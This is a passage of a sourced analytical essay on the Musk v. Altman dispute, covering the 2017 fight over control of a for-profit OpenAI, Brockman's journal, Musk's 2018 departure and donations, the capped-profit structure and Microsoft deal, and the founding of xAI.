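| Directors | Musk's share of the seats | Votes for an ordinary decision | Can Musk's four carry it alone? | Votes to add a director |
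|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 4 | Yes | 6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5 | No | 7 |
| 12 | 33% | 7 | No | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 9 | No | 15 |

Musk's side would have had four of the seven board seats, enough to win every ordinary vote. An eighth director would have ended that majority, but adding one required six of the seven votes, so Musk and one loyal appointee could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. The rule applied to new investors' nominees as well. It also would have let the other three directors stop Musk from adding more friends to the board, and he couldn't have removed them.

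The plan's one gap was that Musk didn't expect to fill his four seats immediately. If he had sat alone with the other three founders, their three votes would have been enough to add a fifth director and begin diluting his influence against his will. He could have closed that gap at any time by appointing his other three directors.

Musk's defence is that his control would have been diluted as the company raised billions from outside investors, who would ask for board seats. He told the jury that he expected to be appointing four of 12 directors within a year or two. That is plausible, but a board majority would also have let him decide when to raise money and from whom, and he was rich enough to wait. Nobody could have made him keep his word that his control would be temporary.

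The founders could have solved this simply by setting a date for Musk to give up two of his seats, or for independent directors to join without his consent. Zilis's notes from two weeks earlier contained a request for that sort of guarantee. Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. He also recalled a "hair-raising" moment when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk answered that he hadn't thought about it much, but maybe it should pass to his children.

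Altman was a defendant when he told that story. Musk set out his plan in a late-night email in which he called himself "super tired", and lawyers would presumably have rewritten the plan. Still, it gave the nonprofit no board seat, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony that he only wanted a company that served the charity.

### "Honest Thoughts"

Musk ended his board email by saying he had "a really good feeling about this". Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. On 19 September they were considering their final commitment, which included a promise not to recruit each other's staff, when they decided they had made a mistake. The next afternoon they sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts".

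Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want that, but the negotiation had shown them how important control was to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he had told them he hated the job. They feared that as the company got closer to AGI, he would decide to keep his control after all. Musk had apparently told them that their power to leave was their best protection. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual and could presumably do without them.

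This argument is about what the rules permitted, so it holds even if Musk was entirely sincere that September, and the arithmetic of the board supports it. Its weakness is that Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they could create "some other structure" without the danger but didn't describe one. That structure would have had to restrain whoever took Musk's place and attract billions of dollars from investors, who usually want to know who is in charge. They also claimed never to have raised their concerns with Musk, which isn't quite right, since Zilis had sent him their non-negotiable demand in August. He may well have thought that his board plan answered it. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the jury the others "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously".

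They had doubts about Altman too. They told him they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term for the quantity a system tries to minimise. They didn't know what he was after, and the reasons he gave for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked whether AGI was his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Brockman testified that Musk had at first seemed open to Altman in the job (Dworetzky and Harris, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). But in the same email, they praised Altman for standing his ground on long-term control when they had been ready to "sweep" the question under the rug.

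They then admitted to some failings of their own, including letting "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They hadn't pushed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough, so by this account greed was a reason to say yes to him. They also offered to give up equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that was what it took to work with him. They would have lost a great deal if he had accepted, though they may have guessed that he wouldn't.

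Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and that he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within the hour he added that he wasn't pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were no longer on offer.

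### Back to the nonprofit, on conditions

Altman wrote the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee they wouldn't leave to do something else. Altman told her he had lost a lot of trust in the two, whose messages he found inconsistent and at times childish. He was going to take ten days away to think about how much he wanted to work with them.

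The three also disagreed about how much a charity could raise. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman said that "Holden", presumably Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was irked by the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and he suggested a figure of $100 million. None of the four founders shared that objection to having a company at all, whoever ran it, that summer.

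Before he would start giving again, Musk wanted the others to commit to staying for two years, to promise not to recruit OpenAI's employees if they left, and to let him appoint two more directors of the nonprofit, Brockman testified, according to Piedmont Exedra. They never agreed. Musk wanted the extra seats even though nobody can own shares in a nonprofit, so the money for Mars can't have been his only reason for wanting control. The others' refusal is harder to interpret. They may have feared his control here too, but OpenAI also wrote that they doubted a nonprofit could raise enough capital and worried that Musk could start a competitor without consequence while they were bound by his terms.

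Accounts differ about when Musk stopped paying. Piedmont Exedra reported that his quarterly donations ended in 2018 and that Brockman believed Musk was putting pressure on the others. PBS's dates suggest that he made his last large gifts in May 2017, before the quarrel over shares. Bloomberg reported that he kept paying the rent for OpenAI's offices until 2020.

### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a private journal through all of this. Musk's lawyers obtained it because each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. The entries for six weeks of August and September 2017 fill about a hundred typed pages. Brockman testified that the journal was a stream of thought in which he tried to puzzle things out and sometimes contradicted himself. It is better evidence of his motives than his emails or testimony because he wasn't writing it for Musk or a jury. However, the public has seen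 only excerpts that lawyers on one side or the other selected.

Some of Brockman's September entries hurt OpenAI. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote, and he asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick, according to Calcalist's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*. He also asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", Fortune (2026) reported. He told Musk's lawyers under oath before the trial that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). His stake was worth about $30 billion by the time of the trial.

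Brockman's entry for 6 November is worse for OpenAI. That day he and Sutskever concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". Musk was by then pressing them to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and Brockman was considering what they could tell him. He wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", and that "the true answer is that we want him out". He expected a nasty fight, after which Musk would say, correctly in Brockman's view, that they "weren't honest with him in the end" about wanting a for-profit without him. After a meeting with Musk, Brockman added that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to steal the nonprofit from Musk and convert it to a b-corp without him.

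OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had taken these lines out of context. By its account, Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's conditions for staying a nonprofit. They thought it would be deceptive to accept and convert later, so they never accepted. OpenAI also wrote that Musk and his staff knew the two men preferred a b-corp. This is a good explanation of the "lie", because Brockman was giving himself a reason not to make a promise. It is less convincing on the other passage, since if Brockman expected Musk's story to be correct, he thought he had been, or was about to be, less than honest. Musk had also already heard from Zilis in September that Brockman and Sutskever would like to continue as a nonprofit. In a January 2026 ruling, the judge wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World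 (2026).

The fuller text also includes passages that Musk's lawyers had no reason to quote. Brockman ranked a b-corp "w/ appropriate control structure" first, then a nonprofit with lots of funding, then quitting to do their own thing. He preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. Sutskever had said earlier that he leaned toward a b-corp but could be happy in a nonprofit, and he felt that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". Altman said he would prefer to keep Musk involved but cared more about keeping the other two happy. OpenAI conceded that its leaders privately considered removing Musk from the board that month.

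Musk comes across rather well in Brockman's notes of their meeting. He complained that he hadn't expected to provide 70 percent of the cash, and that the other famous people listed on the website had contributed nothing. He predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. But he encouraged Brockman to try, and offered to give up some of his title if that would bring in someone who could help.

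### Fear of a dictator or a bid for shares?

Musk had a fair claim to a large stake. He had been the main donor and was going to put up most of the new company's first round, which normally earns an investor most of the shares. His co-founders could answer that he had given $38 million of the up to $1 billion OpenAI announced in 2015, that gifts to a charity don't buy a share of anything, and that they had given things up too. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported Sutskever's testimony that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google. But these arguments are about how to divide the profits, and even a very generous investor has no special claim to sole control of a technology that he thinks could wipe out humanity.

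Musk also had some grounds to suspect that he was paying for somebody else's startup. His co-founders wanted a company, Brockman wanted to be rich, and two months later they were discussing how to have the company without him. Musk told the jury that they really wanted a for-profit in which they owned as much as possible. But he had just spent the summer negotiating for more than half of that same company himself.

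Brockman and Sutskever seem to have resisted Musk partly because they worried about who would control AGI, and not only to get more equity. In August 2017, before anyone was preparing for a trial, Musk's own go-between, Zilis, wrote that the one thing they would not give up was a guarantee against anyone having absolute control of AGI. They had nearly accepted Musk's terms while they thought their shares were good enough, and their refusal sent them back to a nonprofit, where they had no shares. Brockman may have been hoping to gain more later, and the line in his journal about "the economics" supports that reading. But the two also questioned Altman's motives in the same email as Musk's, which they would have had little reason to do if they merely wanted an excuse to be rid of Musk.

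Their motives probably differed. Brockman had both, and we can't tell from the journal which mattered more. Sutskever seems to have acted mostly from fear of Musk's control, since he could have accepted a nonprofit and didn't want to throw Musk out. In 2026 he testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Altman's motives are the hardest to judge. He testified that OpenAI's founders didn't think AGI could be under any one person's control, however good that person's intentions, but in 2017 he was competing with Musk to be chief executive, and his friends couldn't work out why he wanted the job.

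Musk shared their fear. Brockman testified that Musk used to say Hassabis must not become the "Dictator of AGI", and that he himself had come to believe the same about Musk.

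## Why did Musk leave in 2018, and when did he start to object?

After the talks about a for-profit company collapsed, Musk proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla. By OpenAI's account, the lab would have had a billion-dollar budget immediately and exponentially more later. Musk may have wanted to bring Altman too. Zilis testified that a seat for Altman on Tesla's board was "on the table" around late 2017, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Weighed Offering Altman Tesla Board Seat, Jury Told* (2026). But OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla, and the other founders spent the next few months looking for money elsewhere.

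### The coin offering

One idea was an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation raises money by selling digital tokens to the public. Zilis also called it an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would presumably have received a claim on OpenAI's future computing time. On 21 January 2018 Altman warned Musk that people on the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the offering and its possible unintended effects. He planned to ask the whole staff for their views in confidence the next day, and Musk answered, "Absolutely."

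Altman's email, which is in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, doesn't list the safety team's concerns. One plausible worry is that thousands of strangers would own tokens whose price rose with OpenAI's progress, and OpenAI couldn't easily take the tokens back if it needed to slow down. Musk rejected the plan ten days later for a different reason. He expected a "massive loss of credibility" for OpenAI and everyone associated with the offering, including himself. Brockman replied that the others had been coming round to the same view.

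### "Certain failure" and the Tesla plan

Musk rejected the ICO in a much gloomier email on 31 January. That afternoon Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired in 2017 to lead Tesla's self-driving work, had sent him a chart. It showed how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Forty-two minutes later Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two remedies, major expansions of OpenAI and of Tesla's AI work, and thought they might need both. Expanding OpenAI would require much larger donations and a stronger board. He said that if the others didn't fix things, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and publicly distance himself.

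The chart was weak evidence for such a drastic conclusion. Karpathy had called it an imperfect measure, and Brockman pointed out that OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers. But Musk had worried since 2016 that Google would win, so the chart was probably just the trigger. He complained about competition and management, and didn't mention safety research or anyone's profits. If a belief about risk motivated the email, it was his old fear that Google alone would have AGI.

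Brockman replied late that night. He wanted to expand OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with its own AI chips and a massive data centre. He said the people he had been talking to had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. He wrote that the founders' biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he said they had to try their best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into controlling AI, and make clear that "we're not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years, which was far too optimistic.

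The line about remaining a nonprofit helps Musk's case. Twelve weeks earlier, Brockman had written in his journal that they couldn't honestly tell Musk this. "Try our best" is not a promise, and Brockman did mention that Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Still, a donor could reasonably have taken the email as reassurance, and Brockman had reason to know it was misleading.

Musk had meanwhile asked Karpathy what he thought made sense, and Karpathy's answer was mostly about money. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computers, and its parent company could easily afford this out of a yearly profit of about $20 billion. Karpathy believed progress came mainly from scale, because the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and anyone could copy a published improvement almost immediately. If OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but went on publishing,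 it might be "making things worse" by giving Google its ideas for free. Turning OpenAI into a company would attract investment, but building a product would distract the researchers, and the investors might push them in the wrong direction. He therefore suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". OpenAI would help Tesla finish a self-driving system in two or three years, Tesla would sell a lot of cars, and the revenue would pay for AGI.

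Karpathy was right that AGI research would become enormously expensive, but his conclusion that only Tesla could pay for it was much weaker. He was a Tesla employee writing to Tesla's chief executive, and Tesla's progress on self-driving was far slower than he predicted. He also thought other large companies, such as Apple or Amazon, would be a bad fit because of their "incompatible company DNA", but Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI about 18 months later.

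Another objection had come from Brockman and Sutskever's "Honest Thoughts" email the previous September, when they expected Musk to buy the chip company Cerebras through Tesla. Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns doesn't fit OpenAI's mission. If outside investors in OpenAI might push it in the wrong directions, Tesla's shareholders might too.

In February 2018, Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Brockman and Sutskever and called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was the only path that could hope to rival Google, though even then the chance was small. OpenAI dates this view to January in its published timeline and says Musk thought OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. That fairly describes the February email, but the day before, Musk had still allowed that OpenAI might grow on donations.

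The Tesla plan weakens two of Musk's later complaints. It would have put AGI research inside an ordinary company with public shareholders, no cap on their profits and Musk in charge, so he can't have believed that commercial ownership was intolerable in itself. He had also endorsed an argument that open research could do harm by helping Google. He might answer that he favored the plan only because every other option seemed hopeless, but OpenAI could give the same reason for creating its capped-profit company.

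### Why he said he was leaving

OpenAI (2018) announced Musk's departure on 20 February in a post that welcomed new donors, among them the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The reason it gave was that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his leaving would "eliminate a potential future conflict". He would continue to donate and advise. (A month later Zilis had to remind him that he was technically still on the board, and she drafted a one-line resignation for him to send.)

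Eight people familiar with the events gave a different explanation in Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023). By their account, Musk told Altman early in 2018 that OpenAI had fallen fatally behind Google and offered to take control and run it himself. Altman, Brockman and others refused, and Musk left after a power struggle. Few people at OpenAI believed he was leaving because of a conflict of interest.

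The conflict was real, though, and Musk had created much of it. He was still on OpenAI's board when he hired Karpathy, and he wrote to a Tesla vice president that "The OpenAI guys are gonna want to kill me", according to Electrek. Musk told the jury that Karpathy was already planning to leave. Brockman remembered Musk coming to him with "an apology and a confession". In February 2018 Zilis asked Musk whether she should stay close to OpenAI to keep information flowing to him. He told her to stay "close and friendly", but added that he would actively try to move three or four people to Tesla, California Insider reported. Zilis testified that Musk left partly over a concern about the two organisations competing for the same engineers, according to Techzine.

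The published reason for Musk's resignation was a good one, because someone who is about to recruit a charity's researchers should not be on its board. But it doesn't explain why he wanted a rival laboratory at Tesla.

Semafor's version explains that better, but its dates don't quite match the documents. The emails from early 2018 don't include an offer from Musk to run OpenAI. He had demanded control of the planned company the previous summer, and by February he wanted OpenAI to become part of a company he already ran. Semafor's sources may have merged these two episodes, or Musk may have made the offer by phone. This makes little difference to the explanation, because he would have been in charge either way and the others refused.

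Brockman testified that Musk left voluntarily, according to AI Directory. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports his testimony that the others had considered removing Musk but hadn't done so. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Altman told the jury the departure was good for morale. Musk seems to have left because he expected OpenAI to lose to Google and couldn't get the authority to change its course. If the others had accepted the Tesla plan, the conflict of interest would have disappeared and he would probably have stayed.

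### The farewell meeting

Musk spoke to the staff on the day of the announcement. The fullest account comes from the testimony of Joshua Achiam, then a young safety researcher and now OpenAI's chief futurist, which Local News Matters covered. He said that 50 or 60 people attended, almost the whole company. Altman asked Musk a few questions, then let employees ask theirs. Musk told them that Tesla would speed up its AI work and might recruit the same engineers as OpenAI. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress toward overtaking DeepMind and wanted to work separately so he could move faster.

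Several safety staff asked Musk what would happen if he started a race to AGI. Achiam told him that such a race would be reckless, because people knew too little about AGI to build it without first making sure it was safe. Musk got defensive and called him a "jackass", Achiam testified. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden donkey and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

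Achiam admitted to owning more than $10 million of OpenAI's shares, which gave him a reason to favour the company. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), who reported live from the courtroom, Musk denied calling anyone a jackass but said he might have told someone not to be one. But Achiam's account has some support. In 2023, before the lawsuit, Semafor described the speech and its poor reception. The trophy also suggests that Achiam's colleagues at the time saw the exchange as one about safety. Lopatto and Field report that Dario Amodei, who later left to run a competitor, Anthropic, handed it to him. Whatever the exact insult was, Musk's own emails leave little doubt that he wanted to go faster.

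This exchange was probably the clearest disagreement about AI risk in the months around the break. Musk worried about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first and concluded that somebody had to catch up. Achiam thought trying to catch up was dangerous, whoever did it. Altman had not addressed this objection in 2015, and Musk now heard it from OpenAI's own staff. He could have answered that DeepMind was already racing and that holding back would only affect who won.

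But this disagreement doesn't easily explain the break, because Musk was the one arguing for speed and had already decided to go. The other founders were not clearly on Achiam's side either. Brockman had just proposed expanding to 900 people, and OpenAI wrote that Musk encouraged them at the same meeting to follow the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year.

Brockman testified that Musk told the staff he would pursue AI inside Tesla, according to The Nightly. AIChief reported that Brockman also said Musk saw a "zero percent chance" for OpenAI, thought a counterweight to Google mattered most, and planned to keep the AGI work at Tesla secret because "the shareholders wouldn't like it". Brockman was a defendant, and Musk may not have meant to keep the whole project secret. Five weeks after the meeting, Zilis told Musk about a possible public announcement presenting Tesla as a "full-stack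 AI lab", and she called the messaging tricky. But if Brockman's recollection is even roughly right, Musk planned to hide AGI research from the shareholders of the company paying for it.

### How much did Musk give?

Musk backed the $1 billion that OpenAI announced in 2015 with a promise to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide". Most accounts of the trial put his donations at $38 million. His 2024 complaint put them at more than $44 million up to September 2020, and OpenAI wrote that year that it had received less than $45 million from him.

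The totals probably differ because they cover different periods. PBS's $38 million total runs only to May 2017, but AI Directory, citing Brockman's testimony, reported that Musk kept paying until 2020 for the offices OpenAI shared with Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Three more years of rent and smaller gifts could come to another $6 million, although this is only an inference from the dates. When Musk complained on Twitter in March 2023, he gave a figure of about $100 million, more than twice either total in the court case. Semafor used the same number.

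OpenAI said publicly in 2018 that Musk would continue to donate, but apart from paying the rent, he mostly didn't. Semafor reported that this left the nonprofit unable to pay for training large models on supercomputers. That may have been true of the sums OpenAI wanted later, but it wasn't about to run out of money. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth". So losing Musk made OpenAI look for investors sooner than it might have, but it still had time to choose them and negotiate terms.

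OpenAI also called a forensic accountant, Louis Dudney, who had traced Musk's donations and testified that OpenAI spent all of them on the nonprofit's mission, according to Local News Matters. His testimony counters a charge that somebody pocketed the money, but not the complaint that the money built something valuable that investors later came to partly own.

### What did he object to, and when?

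After he left, Musk went on hearing about OpenAI's plans from Altman and Zilis. His known responses over the next four and a half years were these:

| Date | What Musk heard or read | His response | Subject of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April 2018 | Altman plans to sell shares with a maximum return | None in the released emails | None |
| 2 April 2018 | The draft charter | "Sounds fine" | None |
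| 17 December 2018 | Altman is working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft | "Sounds good" | None |
| 26 December 2018 | An article he linked to, beside a name that OpenAI's published copy of the email blacks out | OpenAI has a 0% chance of being relevant | Money, of which it had too little |
| March 2019 | The capped-profit draft, then a news story about it | OpenAI should say he has no financial interest | His own reputation |
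| February 2020 | A critical magazine article about OpenAI | It should be more open, and he has little confidence in its safety | Openness and safety |
| September 2020 | Microsoft gets an exclusive licence to GPT-3, a language model | Microsoft has essentially captured OpenAI | Openness and control |
| October 2022 | OpenAI's valuation reaches $20 billion | "This is a bait and switch" | Money |

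The draft charter gave Musk an early chance to object. It said OpenAI would need "substantial resources" and had to be at the cutting edge, because advocating for safety would not be enough. It also said safety and security concerns would probably reduce how much OpenAI published, and it didn't promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Musk approved it in 51 minutes. He may have skimmed it, but this was at least the third time he had accepted that OpenAI would become less open.

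In the email of 26 December, Musk went further than he had in January. He wrote that unless OpenAI changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%". Even several hundred million dollars would be too little, and it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Nobody had a realistic plan for raising billions a year in gifts, and the other founders could reasonably take this as advice to find investors. But Musk could tell a charity that it needed billions without agreeing to just any terms for getting them.

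### The capped-profit company

Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of OpenAI's new company on 6 March 2019. The company capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. She would keep all of a $400 million share of the profits, but if her share came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get $4 billion of it. The cap would therefore matter only if OpenAI became one of the best investments in history. OpenAI expected that to happen because it thought AGI would be worth vastly more than it owed investors.

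A year earlier, Zilis had told Musk that Altman was considering a cap of 50 times the investment, which would have limited the same investor to $500 million. The first investors' cap was twice as high as the one Musk had heard about, although OpenAI expected to lower the multiple in later rounds.

The cap only limited profits, so OpenAI relied on the nonprofit's board, which controlled the company, to make sure it was careful. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of directors could own shares, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. One weakness was that people involved in raising the money also helped govern the company. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was a leading investor in the round and one of the eight directors,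 and Altman was both a director and the new company's chief executive. Altman took no shares, according to Semafor, and this put off some potential investors, who thought he saw no upside.

On paper, this protected the charity better than the company Musk proposed in 2017 would have. His plan for the board had no seat for the nonprofit and didn't mention a cap.

In his covering email, Altman also told Musk that OpenAI was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment and asked for his advice. The archive contains no direct reply. Five days later Musk forwarded a Bloomberg story whose headline described OpenAI as "Co-Founded by Elon Musk", and asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the for-profit arm. OpenAI later called this his only feedback on the draft. The timing suggests that he was reacting to the headline, so the message doesn't prove that he had studied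 and approved the new structure. But he clearly knew that OpenAI had a for-profit arm, and his request concerned what people might think about him.

OpenAI also says that it offered him shares several times and that he declined. Zilis recalled one such offer in a 2022 text to Altman, which supports OpenAI's account. His refusal suggests that he didn't simply want a share of the profits. But he had wanted a majority stake in 2017, and he may not have been interested in a small holding that gave him no say in the company.

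### Microsoft and the "bait and switch"

Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI less than six months after the capped-profit announcement, and billions more later. Microsoft also supplied the computers, and the two companies built a supercomputer to train the models that led to ChatGPT. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, testified that the partnership appealed to the company partly because it would learn how to expand its cloud service for frontier AI research. Microsoft made further deals with OpenAI in 2021 and 2023. One of its executives told the jury that Microsoft found no conditions involving Musk when it checked before those deals, and that it hadn't asked him.

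Microsoft could veto some transactions but had no majority on the board, and the other investors had the same kind of veto, according to testimony that Lopatto and Field reported. Lopatto remarked that Microsoft got less control than Musk had wanted, for more money. That is true of the formal rights, but a company that provides most of the investment and the computers can put a good deal of pressure on a laboratory without winning any votes. In 2018, Karpathy had warned Musk about pressure from investors.

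Musk began publicly criticising OpenAI in February 2020, two years after he left, when *MIT Technology Review* published a long article about its secrecy and competitiveness. He wrote on Twitter that OpenAI should be more open and that he had no control over it and very limited insight into it. He added that his confidence in Dario Amodei on safety was "not high", but didn't explain why. This appears to be the first time he publicly questioned OpenAI's safety. That September, when Microsoft got an exclusive licence to GPT-3, he wrote that this seemed like the opposite of open.

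The September complaint is the best evidence for Musk in these years. He made it within days of the event, and he was objecting to something new. In 2016 he had agreed that OpenAI might withhold research because it was dangerous, which is different from selling one company special access to a model. Such a sale also relates to his long-standing worry about concentrated power. But he had been ready to give Tesla, and so himself, even more exclusive access to OpenAI's work.

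Musk's next recorded complaint was a private text to Altman, sent at three in the morning on 23 October 2022. He wrote that he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and that he had provided almost all of the "seed, A and most of B round funding". He called it "a bait and switch". Seed, A and B rounds are successive sales of shares in a startup, but Musk had donated to a charity. Altman told Zilis that he didn't know what the A and B rounds were supposed to be. OpenAI has since said that other donors gave it more than $90 million, about twice what Musk gave.

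Even Zilis, who knew Musk well, couldn't tell what he was upset about. She suggested to Altman that it might be the lack of stock, OpenAI's continued use of the name of the organisation he had funded, or "just disagreement with the direction". She didn't mention safety, and neither had Musk. His words fit a donor who felt that he had paid for a charity and got a company, which is a fair grievance even for someone who had turned down shares, but they also fit a man who had missed out on a fortune.

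Altman replied that evening. "I agree this feels bad", he wrote, reminding Musk that OpenAI had offered him equity when it set up the capped-profit company and was still happy to do so. He said he had seen no alternative, given how much capital OpenAI needed, and that he had no equity himself. At the trial Musk's lawyer tried to ask whether the offer was a bribe, but the judge upheld an objection. Altman had treated the problem mainly as one of money, perhaps because Musk's text had given him little reason to think it was about anything else. Shares would not have helped if Musk was mainly worried about what a commercial OpenAI would do with AGI.

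Musk replied that he would be in San Francisco that week to complete his purchase of Twitter and suggested they talk. ChatGPT came out a month later, so its success can't have caused the complaint, although the $20 billion valuation was already a sign of how well OpenAI was doing without him. Semafor's sources said ChatGPT's popularity made him furious. In December he cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data.

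## Why did Musk found xAI, and would a truth-seeking AI be safe?

By February 2023, two months after he cut OpenAI off from Twitter's data, Musk had reportedly set up a competing laboratory under Igor Babuschkin, a researcher who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023). In March he registered a company called X.AI in Nevada. He was its only director, and its secretary was Jared Birchall, who had registered the abandoned for-profit version of OpenAI for him in 2017. That month Musk also signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months.

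He announced the project on Fox News in April as "TruthGPT" and launched the company as xAI on 12 July, with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe". Ronan Farrow explained in The New Yorker's *Elon Musk’s Shadow Rule* that the date was chosen because its month, day and year (7 + 12 + 23) add up to 42, the answer to the ultimate question of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. That evening Musk discussed the company with two members of Congress on Twitter, and on 14 July he and his team took questions from the public.

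### A pause for everybody else?

The Future of Life Institute, to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, organised the letter. Kahn (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed it, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. Inquirer Technology's *Elon Musk Open Letter Urges Pause On AI* reported that they wanted laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson* noted that the signatories wanted only a step back from a "dangerous race" to ever-larger models, not a halt to AI development in general.

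Some people suspected that Musk wanted OpenAI to stop developing its AI while he caught up. The New Yorker reported that while he endorsed the pause, he was recruiting from OpenAI and other competitors and had contacted the leadership of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) quoted Reid Hoffman, who looked "a little bit askance" at signing a pause "while you're trying to accelerate your own effort". Hoffman was hardly neutral, since he was an early OpenAI investor and had since co-founded another AI company, Inflection.

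Still, the pause would have suited Musk. His company had no model to stop training, so it could have spent the six months hiring researchers and installing chips without breaking any promise. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him why he had signed without disclosing xAI. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. That is a poor answer, because people reading a warning about a dangerous race would have wanted to know that one of the most famous signatories was about to join the race.

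Musk most likely wanted a pause when he signed, didn't expect to get one, and had nothing to lose by asking. He had been talking about regulation since 2014. Six months would not have helped him much when he had barely begun to hire, so it doesn't follow that he signed in order to catch up. In July, when a delay would have held back xAI too, he said that delaying AGI by six or twelve months would probably be worthwhile if safety required it.

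### The race argument again

Musk told the members of Congress that he would "press pause" on digital superintelligence if he could, but didn't think this was realistic. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* described this as joining those he couldn't beat. According to the transcript on Readwise, he said two days later that he had struggled with the question for a long time and had resisted working on AGI. He now believed that AGI would happen anyway, so he could "either be a spectator or a participant", and he thought a spectator had little influence. TechCentral reported that he had earlier told Fox he was starting late but would try to create "a third option" alongside the Google and Microsoft camps.

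This is almost exactly the argument Altman sent Musk in May 2015, except that OpenAI has joined Google as a lab that someone has to counterbalance. It also has the same weakness, which is that Musk had to believe his company would do better than the others, and he wasn't entirely sure it would. After recounting how OpenAI had become the opposite of what he intended, he said he hoped xAI would not be "even worse".

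One reason Musk gave for expecting better from xAI was that it had no public shareholders, who in his view push companies like Google and Microsoft in questionable directions. That advantage didn't last, because SpaceX bought xAI and was soon preparing to sell its own shares to the public, as *The cofounder shakeup at xAI is vintage Elon Musk* mentions.

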